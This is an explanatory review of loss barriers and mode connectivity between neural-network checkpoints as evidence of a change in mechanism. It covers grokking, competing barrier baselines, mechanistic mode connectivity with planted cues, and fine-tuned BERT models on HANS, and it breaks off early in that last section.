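# Loss barriers and mode connectivity between checkpoints as evidence of a change of mechanism

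## What a loss barrier is and why it is measured across a training transition

A loss barrier is a rise in a neural network's loss, the error score that training reduces, along the straight line between two settings of the network's weights. Researchers measure loss barriers to find out how two trained networks are related. Some also measure them between two moments in the training of a single network, one before and one after a sudden gain in performance. They hope to learn whether the network reorganised itself and began to solve its task in a new way, or whether it improved in small steps until the improvement crossed a threshold and became visible in the test score.

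Thresholds like that are easy to create by accident. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a proof that a pass-or-fail score can flip while the underlying quantity changes only in small increments, and so treats a jump as "evidence about the metric and the crossing point". Exact-match scoring makes the jump sharper. For example, an answer might have ten parts that succeed or fail independently, and count only when all ten are right. A network that improves from 80 to 95 per cent on each part then improves from 11 to 60 per cent on the whole answer, so the test curve alone cannot distinguish a reorganisation from steady progress.

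The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on other examples only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo 97 (clock arithmetic with 97 hours), using half of the possible problems for training and the other half for testing. The network was close to perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps. It showed very little improvement on the test half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to do as well there as on the training half.

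Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens during that plateau, though perhaps less than their vocabulary suggests. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it turns each number into an angle and adds by rotation. They then looked for this algorithm in earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and found it developing well before test accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped during a later clean-up phase, when weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular computation) forming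 gradually while accuracy stays flat, but takes this as support for the opposite reading, that grokking is an internal reorganisation and not a refinement. Both could be right about the network if one mechanism slowly replaces another.

Evidence of this quality takes a lot of work to obtain. Progress measures usually come from an analysis of the finished mechanism, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and researchers then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For most networks, nobody has done that analysis. Measuring a loss barrier requires only two checkpoints and some data, which explains much of its appeal.

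### The straight line between two checkpoints

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. A complete set of weight values is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Linear interpolation between two checkpoints A and B of the same architecture mixes them weight by weight into (1−s)A + sB, where s runs from 0 to 1 and s = 0.5 gives the plain average. One loads each mixture into the network and measures its loss on a dataset, without any further training.

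A mixture is not guaranteed to work. In logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a straight line between two low points stays low. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, checked this at 11 values of s and found barriers of at most 0.12 of a percentage point of error across two optimisers and two batch sizes. Deeper networks with non-linear layers have no such guarantee. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured test error along the line between two separately trained copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, on a set of small pictures in ten classes. The error rose to 90 per cent in the middle of the line, the same as random guessing.

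### Three baselines

L(s) is the loss of the mixture at s, so L(0) and L(1) are the losses of the two checkpoints. To turn the curve L(s) into a single number, we have to decide what the loss would have been without a barrier. Published papers define this baseline in at least three ways.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest point on the path and subtract the mean of the two endpoints:

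max L(s) − ½ [L(0) + L(1)]

They state the formula for classification error, the share of wrong answers, and count anything under two percentage points as no barrier. They compare pairs of networks that have finished training and are nearly equal in quality. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formula, applied to the loss, and its definition requires the two endpoint losses to be about the same.

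Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, compare each mixture with the same mix of the endpoint losses, and take the largest excess:

max { L(s) − [(1−s) L(0) + s L(1)] }

The part in square brackets is the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses on a graph. Entezari and colleagues chose it so that a loss that changes at a constant rate from one network to the other has no barrier.

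Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, ask only whether some mixture is worse than both endpoints:

L(s) > max { L(0), L(1) } for some s

This is a yes-or-no test, but subtracting the loss at the worse endpoint from the highest loss on the path gives the height of the barrier.

All three definitions agree when the endpoints have equal loss. Checkpoints from before and after a jump rarely have equal loss, so the definitions give different results for them. Suppose the early checkpoint has a loss of 2.0, the late one has a loss of 0.2, and the mixtures between them behave as follows.

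| s | Loss on the path | Chord | Excess over chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The highest loss on the path is 2.0 and the mean of the endpoint losses is 1.1, so the formula of Frankle and colleagues gives a barrier of 0.9. The loss rises at most 0.7 above the straight line between the endpoint losses. The test of Gotmare and colleagues gives a barrier of 0, because no mixture has a higher loss than the early checkpoint.

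The 0.9 comes entirely from the gap between the endpoints' losses. The highest loss on a path is at least the loss of its worse end, so the mean-based barrier is at least half the gap, here half of 1.8. A linear decrease in loss from 2.0 to 0.2 would also give a barrier of 0.9. Applying this formula across a sharp improvement therefore always gives a positive barrier.

Measured as an excess over the chord, the barrier in the table is 0.7, even though the loss falls all the way along the path. The excess shows that the improvement comes late on the line, and it can be very large without any hill. If the loss stayed at 2.0 until s = 0.9 and only then fell, the excess would be 1.62. The chord measure is really a test of convexity. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same formula, points out that the absence of a barrier is a necessary condition for the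 loss to be convex in that region. The worse-endpoint test does require a hill, but it misses many cases where the loss stays high without rising above the worse endpoint. With an early loss of 2.0, for example, a mixture right next to the good checkpoint could have a loss of 1.9 and not count as a barrier.

Interpolated networks sometimes have lower loss than the networks they come from, so *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures some barriers upwards from a local minimum on the path. A barrier between checkpoints from before and after a transition is close to meaningless without a baseline. Recent work on checkpoints with unequal losses now mostly uses the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses, so a barrier reported without a baseline is best read as an excess over the chord.

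### Why the line is straight

Garipov and colleagues showed that the straight line between two trained networks passes through high loss. They also used an algorithm to search for a third point in weight space such that the path from one network to the third point and on to the other had low loss throughout. The algorithm found such a point for a range of architectures, with training loss and test error nearly constant along the path. Mode connectivity means that some path of low loss, straight or bent, joins two trained networks.

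If nearly every pair of networks is connected by a bent path, finding one is little help in telling networks apart. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, give this as their reason for using only straight lines. Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier on the straight line between them is near zero.

A basin is a set of solutions that are all linearly connected to one another. Neyshabur and colleagues complain that authors often use the word loosely for any area of low loss, and they define it more strictly as a convex region in which the loss stays close to its average and beyond which it rises. Under the simpler definition, a chain of linearly connected solutions is not always a basin. A may be linearly connected to B, and B to C, while the line from A to C passes through high loss, as it would if the three lay along a bend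 in a valley. Training can follow such a bend without its loss ever going up, so a barrier between an early and a late checkpoint does not show that the loss rose during the training between them.

### Training loss and test loss

One can compute the loss on the training examples or on examples the network has not seen, and for a pair of checkpoints on either side of grokking the two can give quite different results. Both checkpoints fit the training data, so their training losses are near zero, the three baselines nearly coincide, and any barrier is a real rise in loss above both endpoints. On the test data, the early checkpoint does badly and the late one does well, so the endpoint losses are very unequal and the table above applies.

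An invented example shows how much the definitions can disagree. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Suppose the task has 97 possible answers and the halfway mixture gives each the same probability. Its loss is then ln 97, about 4.6, on both training and test examples. If both checkpoints have training loss near 0, the barrier on the training data is about 4.6 by any of the definitions. On the test data, suppose the early checkpoint is confidently wrong, with a loss of 8, and the late one has a loss near 0. Subtracting the mean of the endpoints from the highest loss on the path gives a barrier of 4.0, and subtracting the chord gives 0.6. The worse-endpoint test finds no barrier, even though the halfway network performs at chance. Networks do make confident errors like this on the plateau. Power and colleagues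 saw the loss on held-out problems rise from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plot training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss typically looks like an L, dropping and then staying low however large the weights become. The test loss looks like a U, low only for weights of middling size. They attribute grokking to this difference in shape. Along a line within the flat part of the L, the training loss stays low, while the test loss may change a great deal.

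Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, measured training-loss and test-loss barriers in the same experiment. They trained a network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. At many points in training, they branched off copies, changed the penalty for 500 updates, then restored it and continued training. They compared each copy with the undisturbed run, using the checkpoints at which each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. The training-loss barrier was present for early disturbances and collapsed for late ones. The test-loss barrier stayed close to zero for most disturbance times, so Lin and Wang would have missed most of the change if they had measured only test loss.

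Researchers have sensible reasons for measuring the barrier on either training data or held-out data. Kwok and colleagues report training loss because they study the landscape in which training takes place. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of how single passages affect the training of a language model, uses text that no model saw, so that memorisation cannot distort the barrier. For a transition that shows up only in test performance, it seems wise to measure both.

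### What the endpoints have in common

Barriers also mean different things for pairs of networks with different histories, and the literature does not always keep these apart.

The direct way to study a transition is to compare checkpoints from before and after it in the same run. Gotmare and colleagues made such comparisons and found barriers under one learning-rate schedule but not under another. A comparison like this can show whether the two checkpoints lie in one convex region of low loss. Some papers also infer a change in features. For example, *FreeMOCA* (2026), on a malware classifier that learns new tasks in sequence, reports a barrier of 0.26 between the first two solutions on one dataset and says that it reflects "substantial feature reorganization". That may well be true, but the barrier measures only loss along a line between the solutions. Inferring a change in features also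 requires a reason to think that barriers separate networks with different features but not networks with the same features.

A spawning experiment compares two branches of one training run. Frankle and colleagues copy a network at some step, train both copies to the end with the data in different random orders, and measure the barrier between the final networks. Kwok and colleagues remove the randomness and perturb one copy once, sometimes by changing a single weight. If the final networks are linearly connected, then by the time the copies separated, that kind of disturbance no longer affected which basin the run would end in. The run need not settle on a basin at the same time as any change in mechanism. It could settle early, and both copies could then go through the same transition much later. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) interpolates between pairs of networks that share a starting checkpoint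 and a sequence of training phases, and notes that the shared start does not by itself rule out a barrier, so the barrier has to be measured.

When two networks are trained separately from different random weights, a barrier between them may reflect only how their neurons are numbered. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer, and moving their connections with them, leaves the network's function unchanged but puts it at a different point in weight space. Entezari and colleagues therefore ask how many barriers would disappear if one first put the neurons of both networks in matching order. Comparing separately trained networks can show how much the solutions reached by training vary, but it gives only indirect evidence about a transition within one run, because there each neuron continues from its own earlier state. *Learned, Then Lost* uses such comparisons as a baseline, measuring the barrier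 between two runs with the same random seed against the barriers of 28 pairs with different seeds.

Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from these barriers about a network's mechanism, meaning the way it gets its answers, identified either by the input features it depends on or by its internal circuit. Some think a barrier marks a difference in mechanism, because networks that depend on different input features are not connected by a straight path of low loss. Others think a barrier proves little, because barriers also arise between networks that compute the same thing. A third view is that a network can change mechanisms without a barrier, so the absence of one does not show that the mechanism stayed the same.

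## The view that a barrier marks a different mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) make the most developed case that a barrier is a sign of a different mechanism. Photographs often show the same kind of object against the same kind of background, so a classifier can often label them correctly from either. A network that relies on background may do as well on the training data as one that relies on shape, but the one that relies on shape is much more likely to cope with an unfamiliar setting. Lubana and colleagues ask whether paths of low loss connect such networks. They conjecture that a barrier on the straight line between two networks means that they rely on different features.

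### Mechanisms as sets of invariances

To make "rely on" precise, Lubana and colleagues assume that a process generates each image and its label from a list of independent hidden variables, called latents. One latent might set the object's shape and another the background. They also assume that the process can be reversed, so each image corresponds to exactly one list.

A unit intervention sets one latent to a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. To apply it to an image, one recovers the image's latents, changes one, and generates a new image from them. This counterfactual image, such as the same cow in front of a different background, keeps the original label.

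A network is invariant to an intervention if the counterfactual images do not raise its loss. In symbols, for a dataset D and an intervention on latent i:

L(D) = average over α of L(D with latent i set to α)

A network passes this test for the background latent if it ignores backgrounds, and fails if it predicts the label from them. Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂), where I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network with weights θ is invariant.

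Lubana and colleagues prove that a network invariant to each of two unit interventions is also invariant to both together, and that a network that fails either one also fails the combination. Testing the latents one at a time is therefore enough. Without this result, 20 latents would require more than a million tests. The proof requires each intervention to change only its own latent. Broader changes could cancel out, for example by turning an object one way and then back.

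Mechanistic connectivity is a stricter version of mode connectivity. It requires the loss to stay low along the path on every counterfactual dataset and the original one, so all the networks on the path share the same invariances. No such path can join two mechanistically dissimilar networks, because the mechanism would have to change somewhere along it.

### The conjecture, and what the proof covers

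Conjecture 1 is that if two minimisers of the loss on the same dataset cannot be linearly connected, up to architectural symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. A minimiser here is any setting of the weights whose loss on the dataset is below some small threshold.

Architectural symmetries include renumbering neurons and rescaling layers, for example by doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it. Neither changes what the network computes, so the conjecture would fail immediately without this exception. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for some multi-layer regression models, the loss between solutions related by a symmetry can rise without limit, even if one also renumbers neurons in the first two layers. In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues correct only for renumbering, on the grounds that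 ordinary training rarely arrives at the rescaled copies. This seems fair for networks trained with the usual methods.

The conjecture also requires both endpoints to have low loss on the same dataset. Two checkpoints on either side of grokking meet this condition on the training data. A language model's checkpoints from before and after it learns a task usually do not, because the early one still has high loss on the task. In that case the conjecture does not apply, however high the barrier between them.

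Lubana and colleagues write that they can prove the conjecture in a simplified setting, for a network with one hidden layer, but they prove something closer to its converse. The network averages the outputs of its hidden neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The data contain several attributes that each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity, K. A single cut separates the two classes when K = 0, but when K = 4 the classes alternate in five bands, so the network has to learn four boundaries.

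The argument starts from two networks that fit the data exactly and are linearly connected, so the output for each training example must stay constant along the line between them. A neuron that switches on or off along the line always puts an upward bend in the output. No other neuron can cancel that bend, because the network adds its neurons' outputs with equal positive weights. So no neuron switches, and the same neurons must be active in both networks for each example.

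Lubana and colleagues combine this with earlier findings that gradient descent favours the simplest attribute that predicts the label. They argue that networks using attributes of different complexity activate their neurons at different rates, so no renumbering of the neurons can make their activity match. They conclude in Theorem 1 that two such networks cannot be linearly connected.

This theorem says that a difference in mechanism implies a barrier, and the conjecture is the converse. In the small model, if there is no barrier on the straight line between two checkpoints, the theorem implies that the network has not switched to an attribute of different complexity. People usually want to infer a new mechanism from a barrier, and that inference still depends on the conjecture.

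Closing the gap would require proving that two networks with the same invariances always have matching neuron activity after some renumbering. The straight line between them would then have no barrier, because no neuron would switch on or off along it and every mixture of the two networks would output a mixture of two correct answers. As a shortcut, Lubana and colleagues propose comparing the average share of active neurons in the two networks, but equal averages do not guarantee a match. Suppose each network has two neurons and receives two inputs. In one network, the same neuron is active for both inputs, while in the other, a different neuron is active for each. Half of the neurons are active for every input in both networks, but no renumbering makes their activity match.

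The support for the conjecture is therefore experimental, even in this small model. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 examples containing attributes with K = 0 and K = 4. Two networks that both used the complex attribute were linearly connected once their neurons were put in matching order. A network trained with only the simple attribute was linearly connected to one trained with both, which had learned to use only the simple one. A network using the simple attribute was not linearly connected to one using the complex attribute. These results match the conjecture's predictions, but they cover only a few pairs of networks.

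Lubana and colleagues accept that the conjecture does not imply its converse, that linearly connected networks must share a mechanism. Two different attributes of equal complexity could produce the same neuron activity, in which case there would be no barrier between the networks. In a purely linear model, any two exact solutions are linearly connected, whichever attributes they rely on. Lubana and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in practice, because gradient descent should learn all the equally simple attributes at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still states that a barrier between checkpoints suggests different mechanisms but that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same one.

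Some of the practical advice in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* relies on the converse of the conjecture. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) often leaves a network linearly connected to its starting point, and Lubana and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that it also leaves the mechanism in place. The conjecture doesn't support that inference, though their tests on counterfactual images do.

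### Experiments with planted cues

In natural photographs it is hard to change one latent and nothing else. Lubana and colleagues therefore planted artificial cues in three sets of images:

- In CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depended on the label.
- In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the label and its position gave the second.
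- In Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from the class with the same number.

The cues are much easier to learn than the objects, so networks tend to use them. Lubana and colleagues also varied the share of training images that carried a cue.

They tested each network on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the original cue but a different underlying picture. In the last version, the correct answer is the class the cue indicates. High accuracy there means the network relies on the cue, since a network that does not use it should score about 10 per cent on ten classes.

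One set of experiments compared networks trained from scratch on images with cues and on images without them. The networks were VGG-13 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers. Accuracy fell along the straight line between them, and it still fell after Lubana and colleagues had put the neurons in matching order. Like Garipov and colleagues, they then looked for a curved path between the two networks, A and B, by way of a third point, C:

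(1−s)²A + 2s(1−s)C + s²B

Such paths kept accuracy high on the kind of data used to find them, so the networks were mode connected. But points along the same path behaved differently on the counterfactual images, so the networks were not mechanistically connected.

Earlier mathematical results imply that if each layer has at least one more neuron than it needs to fit the data, a continuous path of zero loss connects any two exact solutions, even if they rely on different mechanisms.

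The barriers on the straight lines are limited evidence of a different mechanism, because separately trained networks often have barriers between them anyway. The comparison needs a control pair of separately trained networks that both use the cue. The one-hidden-layer experiment has such a control. For the deep networks, the figures compare a network trained with cues to either one trained without them or its own fine-tuned version, so they do not show how high a barrier would be between two deep networks that share a mechanism. Matching the neurons helps, but the method is greedy and can miss a better match.

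The fine-tuning experiments avoid most of this problem because one endpoint is trained from the other. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained with cues and trained them for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) on images without cues, using several learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. When only some of the original training images had a cue, fine-tuning at a small or medium rate left the network linearly connected to its starting point on images with cues, and it still depended on the cue. Fine-tuning at a large rate produced a barrier, and the resulting network ignored the cue.

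A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every original training image had carried a cue. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had no useful features to build on and had to create a new way of solving the task.

Barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together in these runs, across two architectures and three datasets. Lubana and colleagues also cite work by Juneja and colleagues on language models as independent support. This is good evidence for a correlation under the conditions tested, but two of those conditions, the learning rate and how much the network had to relearn, obviously influence both outcomes.

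### Fine-tuning that creates a barrier on purpose

If a barrier means a different mechanism, then pushing a network across a barrier should change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network θ_C that relies on a cue, and uses 2,500 clean images without the cue along with images that have it. Its loss has three terms:

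L = cross-entropy + barrier loss + (1/K) × invariance loss

where K is now the number of classes.

The cross-entropy term is the usual loss on the clean images. It keeps the network accurate when there is no cue.

The barrier loss is computed along the straight line between the network in training, θ, and the original network, θ_C. At each step, the method picks a random point on the line, measures the loss there on images with cues, and penalises the distance between that loss and 1. Without this target, training could keep raising the loss forever, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

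For each class, the invariance loss penalises the squared distance between the network's average representation of images with cues and its average representation of clean images, both taken from the layer before the output. This favours networks that represent a class the same way whether or not the cue is present.

The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60 per cent of the original training images had cues. All methods used the same 2,500 clean images.

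| Method | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the higher rate, the network classified 75.7 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 23.6 per cent of images with a random cue. Connectivity-based fine-tuning raised the second figure to 73.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. It also reduced accuracy on random images from 83.4 per cent to about chance. The network kept much of what it had originally learned, since one trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5 per cent.

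The results were less complete on CIFAR-100. With cues on 60 per cent of the original images, accuracy under a random cue rose from 12.8 to 36.4 per cent. But the network scored 65.0 per cent with the right cue and 42.7 per cent with none, so it was still using the cue. Lubana and colleagues describe the representations their method produces as completely invariant to cues, which fits the CIFAR-10 figures much better than the CIFAR-100 ones.

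Lubana and colleagues removed the barrier loss and the invariance loss in turn to find out what each term contributes. These are the results when 70 per cent of the original training images had cues.

| Dataset | Terms used with cross-entropy | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Barrier | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Invariance | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
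| CIFAR-10 | Both | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Barrier | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Invariance | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| Dominoes | Barrier | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Dominoes | Invariance | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| Dominoes | Both | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the barrier term alone is enough to stop the network from following the cue. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for most of the reduction in cue-following, and the invariance term alone has almost no effect.

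With the barrier term, the Dominoes network is right on 74.6 per cent of pictures without a cue but only 28.2 per cent with the correct cue. Lubana and colleagues explain that the network has become anti-correlated with the cue, meaning that it treats the cue as evidence against the class it indicates. That may be partly right, but accuracy is about as low with a random cue, which suggests that the attached clothing picture disturbs the network whatever it shows. A network trained from scratch on images without the attached pictures also dropped from 48.5 to 31 per cent when they were added. Under either explanation, the network no longer follows the cue but has not become invariant to it.

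In these results, creating a barrier appears to change the mechanism, as the conjecture predicts, but the barrier term also directly penalises the network in training for having very low loss on images with cues. This happens because the term samples points along the whole line, and one end of the line is that network. It samples the two ends about 60 per cent as often as the middle, but it also scales each update by the point's closeness to the network in training, which gives points near that end more influence.

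A network that follows the cue has very low loss on images with cues, so the penalty discourages use of the cue whether or not there is a barrier. The conjecture requires the network to be a minimiser on these images, and the penalty also pushes it away from being one. A cleaner test would apply the penalty only near the middle of the line and keep the loss low at both ends.

### The learning rate as a common cause

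A large learning rate could produce a barrier and a change of mechanism separately. Larger updates move a network further through weight space, so a straight line back to its starting point is more likely to pass through high loss. If larger updates also make networks stop relying on easy cues for some other reason, barriers and new mechanisms would appear together without one being a sign of the other.

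Recent work makes this more plausible. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data in which an easy feature usually, but not always, matched the label. In one dataset, each image contained two digits, and the brighter one was the shortcut. Networks trained at high learning rates relied less on the brighter digit and more on the one that determined the label. Similar shifts away from the shortcut appeared across several datasets and architectures. The researchers attribute them to examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which networks misclassify with great confidence when the learning rate is high. They did not measure barriers, but the result shows that the learning rate can affect what a network relies on.

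*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) covers a case closer to fine-tuning, in a simple model that multiplies two layers of weights element by element. The model starts with features from earlier training and then learns a task that needs a partly different set. Both large and small learning rates bring the training loss close to zero, but the large rate makes the model forget many of the old features that the new task does not need, while the small rate leaves it closer to where it started.

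Lubana and colleagues left large learning rates out of their main comparison. They report that fine-tuning on the 2,500 clean images with a large rate did make networks ignore the cue, but that accuracy on clean images was often poor. They attribute this to the large rate making fine-tuning much like training from scratch. If so, the barrier in those runs could reflect how much of the old network survived, and the loss of cue dependence would be only part of the change.

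However, the learning rate cannot explain all the results. When every original training image had a cue, even a small rate produced a barrier and a new mechanism. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also started at the same rate as one of the ordinary fine-tuning runs, 0.01, but had very different results. These cases suggest that the common cause, if there is one, is broader than the learning rate, perhaps how far the weights move.

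One could separate these explanations fairly simply by training a network that relies on a cue further, at a large learning rate, on images that still have the cue. If a barrier appeared while the network kept using the cue in the same way, the conjecture would be false for that pair. In the fine-tuning runs of Lubana and colleagues, the new data never had cues, so every run at a large learning rate also encouraged the network to stop using them.

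Changes of mechanism also come in degrees. In ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy on random images was 83.4 per cent when 60 per cent of the original images had cues, and 46.6 per cent when 90 per cent did. At a learning rate of 0.001, it stayed near 90 per cent throughout. The network in the middle of this range has partly stopped using the cue, but the strict definition of invariance doesn't allow for partial change. The height of a barrier might track such changes better than a yes-or-no conjecture suggests, but that is a different claim and would need its own evidence.

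### Mechanism as invariance and mechanism as circuit

Lubana and colleagues define a mechanism by the changes to the input that do not change the loss, regardless of what happens inside the network. Two networks with different circuits but the same invariances therefore count as having the same mechanism.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe what such a pair could look like. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy seemed to do this in two ways. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" circuit adds by rotation, as Nanda and colleagues described. The "pizza" circuit averages the two numbers' points, which gives a point inside the circle, and determines which slice that point lies in.

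The circuits leave different traces in the output scores. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency w, the scores are:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, the pizza circuit gives weak scores when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, since their average is close to the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles at once. In one pizza network, accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with a single circle to 91.4 per cent with three.

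In both kinds of network, changing either input while keeping the old label raises the loss, so neither network is invariant to a change in a or b. If a and b are the latents, the two networks are mechanistically similar. By the conjecture, they should then be linearly connected after allowing for symmetries, if they have the same architecture. Zhong and colleagues mostly obtained the two circuits by varying how much a network could use attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs. They also found that small changes in settings or starting weights could change which circuit a network learned, so it should be possible to compare the two circuits fairly within one architecture.

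Either result would raise a problem for the view that a barrier marks a different mechanism. If a barrier remained, Conjecture 1 would be false as stated, although one could still hold the looser view that barriers mark different circuits. If there were no barrier, the conjecture would not be refuted, but testing for a barrier would have failed to reveal a change of circuit.

The example is now less secure. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits carry out the same general algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number by combining several pieces of partial information about its remainder. They compare the circuits to two versions of one search program that store their data differently.

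In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including one labelled as a clock, and found the same disc-shaped representation in both kinds of network. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in each group of neurons that shared a frequency. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account also needs revision.

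Even so, the disagreement shows that whether two networks have the same mechanism can depend on the level of description. They may seem to have different mechanisms at the level of individual operations but have the same one at the level of the algorithm. We cannot tell from a barrier which level is the right one.

Networks can also agree on every prediction and differ much more deeply than the clock and the pizza do. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table for modular addition with a shared rule. A small disturbance to the table can change one answer without affecting the others, but a disturbance to the rule changes many answers together. Lžičař counts p²(p − 1) independent ways in which the table's predictions can change and p − 1 for the rule, where p is the modulus. For p = 59, the counts are 201,898 and 58. Interpolating between two networks also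 disturbs their weights, so it might detect differences of this sort that tests on inputs miss. This is a reason to keep measuring barriers even if the definition by invariances proves too coarse.

In grokking, a network that memorises a table of answers and one that learns the rule can count as having the same mechanism or different ones, depending on which latents the researcher chooses. If the latents are the two numbers in each problem, a and b, both networks depend on both latents, so they count as mechanistically similar. If the latents are instead the sum and difference of a and b, the generalising network is invariant to changes in the difference, because the sum alone fixes the answer, but the memorising network is not, because such changes lead to problems it has never seen.

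## Separate regions and separate heuristics in fine-tuned language models

Lubana and colleagues planted the cues that made their networks differ. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between language models that had not been deliberately made different. They compared many copies of Google's language model BERT, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Within each task, the copies were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and usually also the starting weights of the classifier head, the final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

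The fine-tuned copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but the loss rose along the straight line between the weights of some pairs. The two copies in such a pair tended to behave differently from each other on specially constructed sentences. This is the best evidence so far that, in networks trained in the usual way, a loss barrier marks a difference in mechanism, meaning the features of the input that a network depends on.

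### Sentences that a word-overlap heuristic gets wrong

Most of the analysis concerns MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. For example, "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat was scared by the dog", but not "the dog was scared by the cat". Both hypotheses share the words "dog", "cat" and "scared" with the premise, so a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap gets the first right and the second wrong.

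McCoy and colleagues built a diagnostic set called HANS in 2019 to expose shortcuts of this kind. Its sentence pairs test for three rules of thumb, which accept a hypothesis if it reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete grammatical unit (a constituent). Juneja and colleagues mainly use the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so a model that always follows the rule being tested scores zero on them.

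BERT often comes close to that. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.6 per cent on MNLI but 9.5 ± 9.8 per cent on the word-overlap part of HANS.

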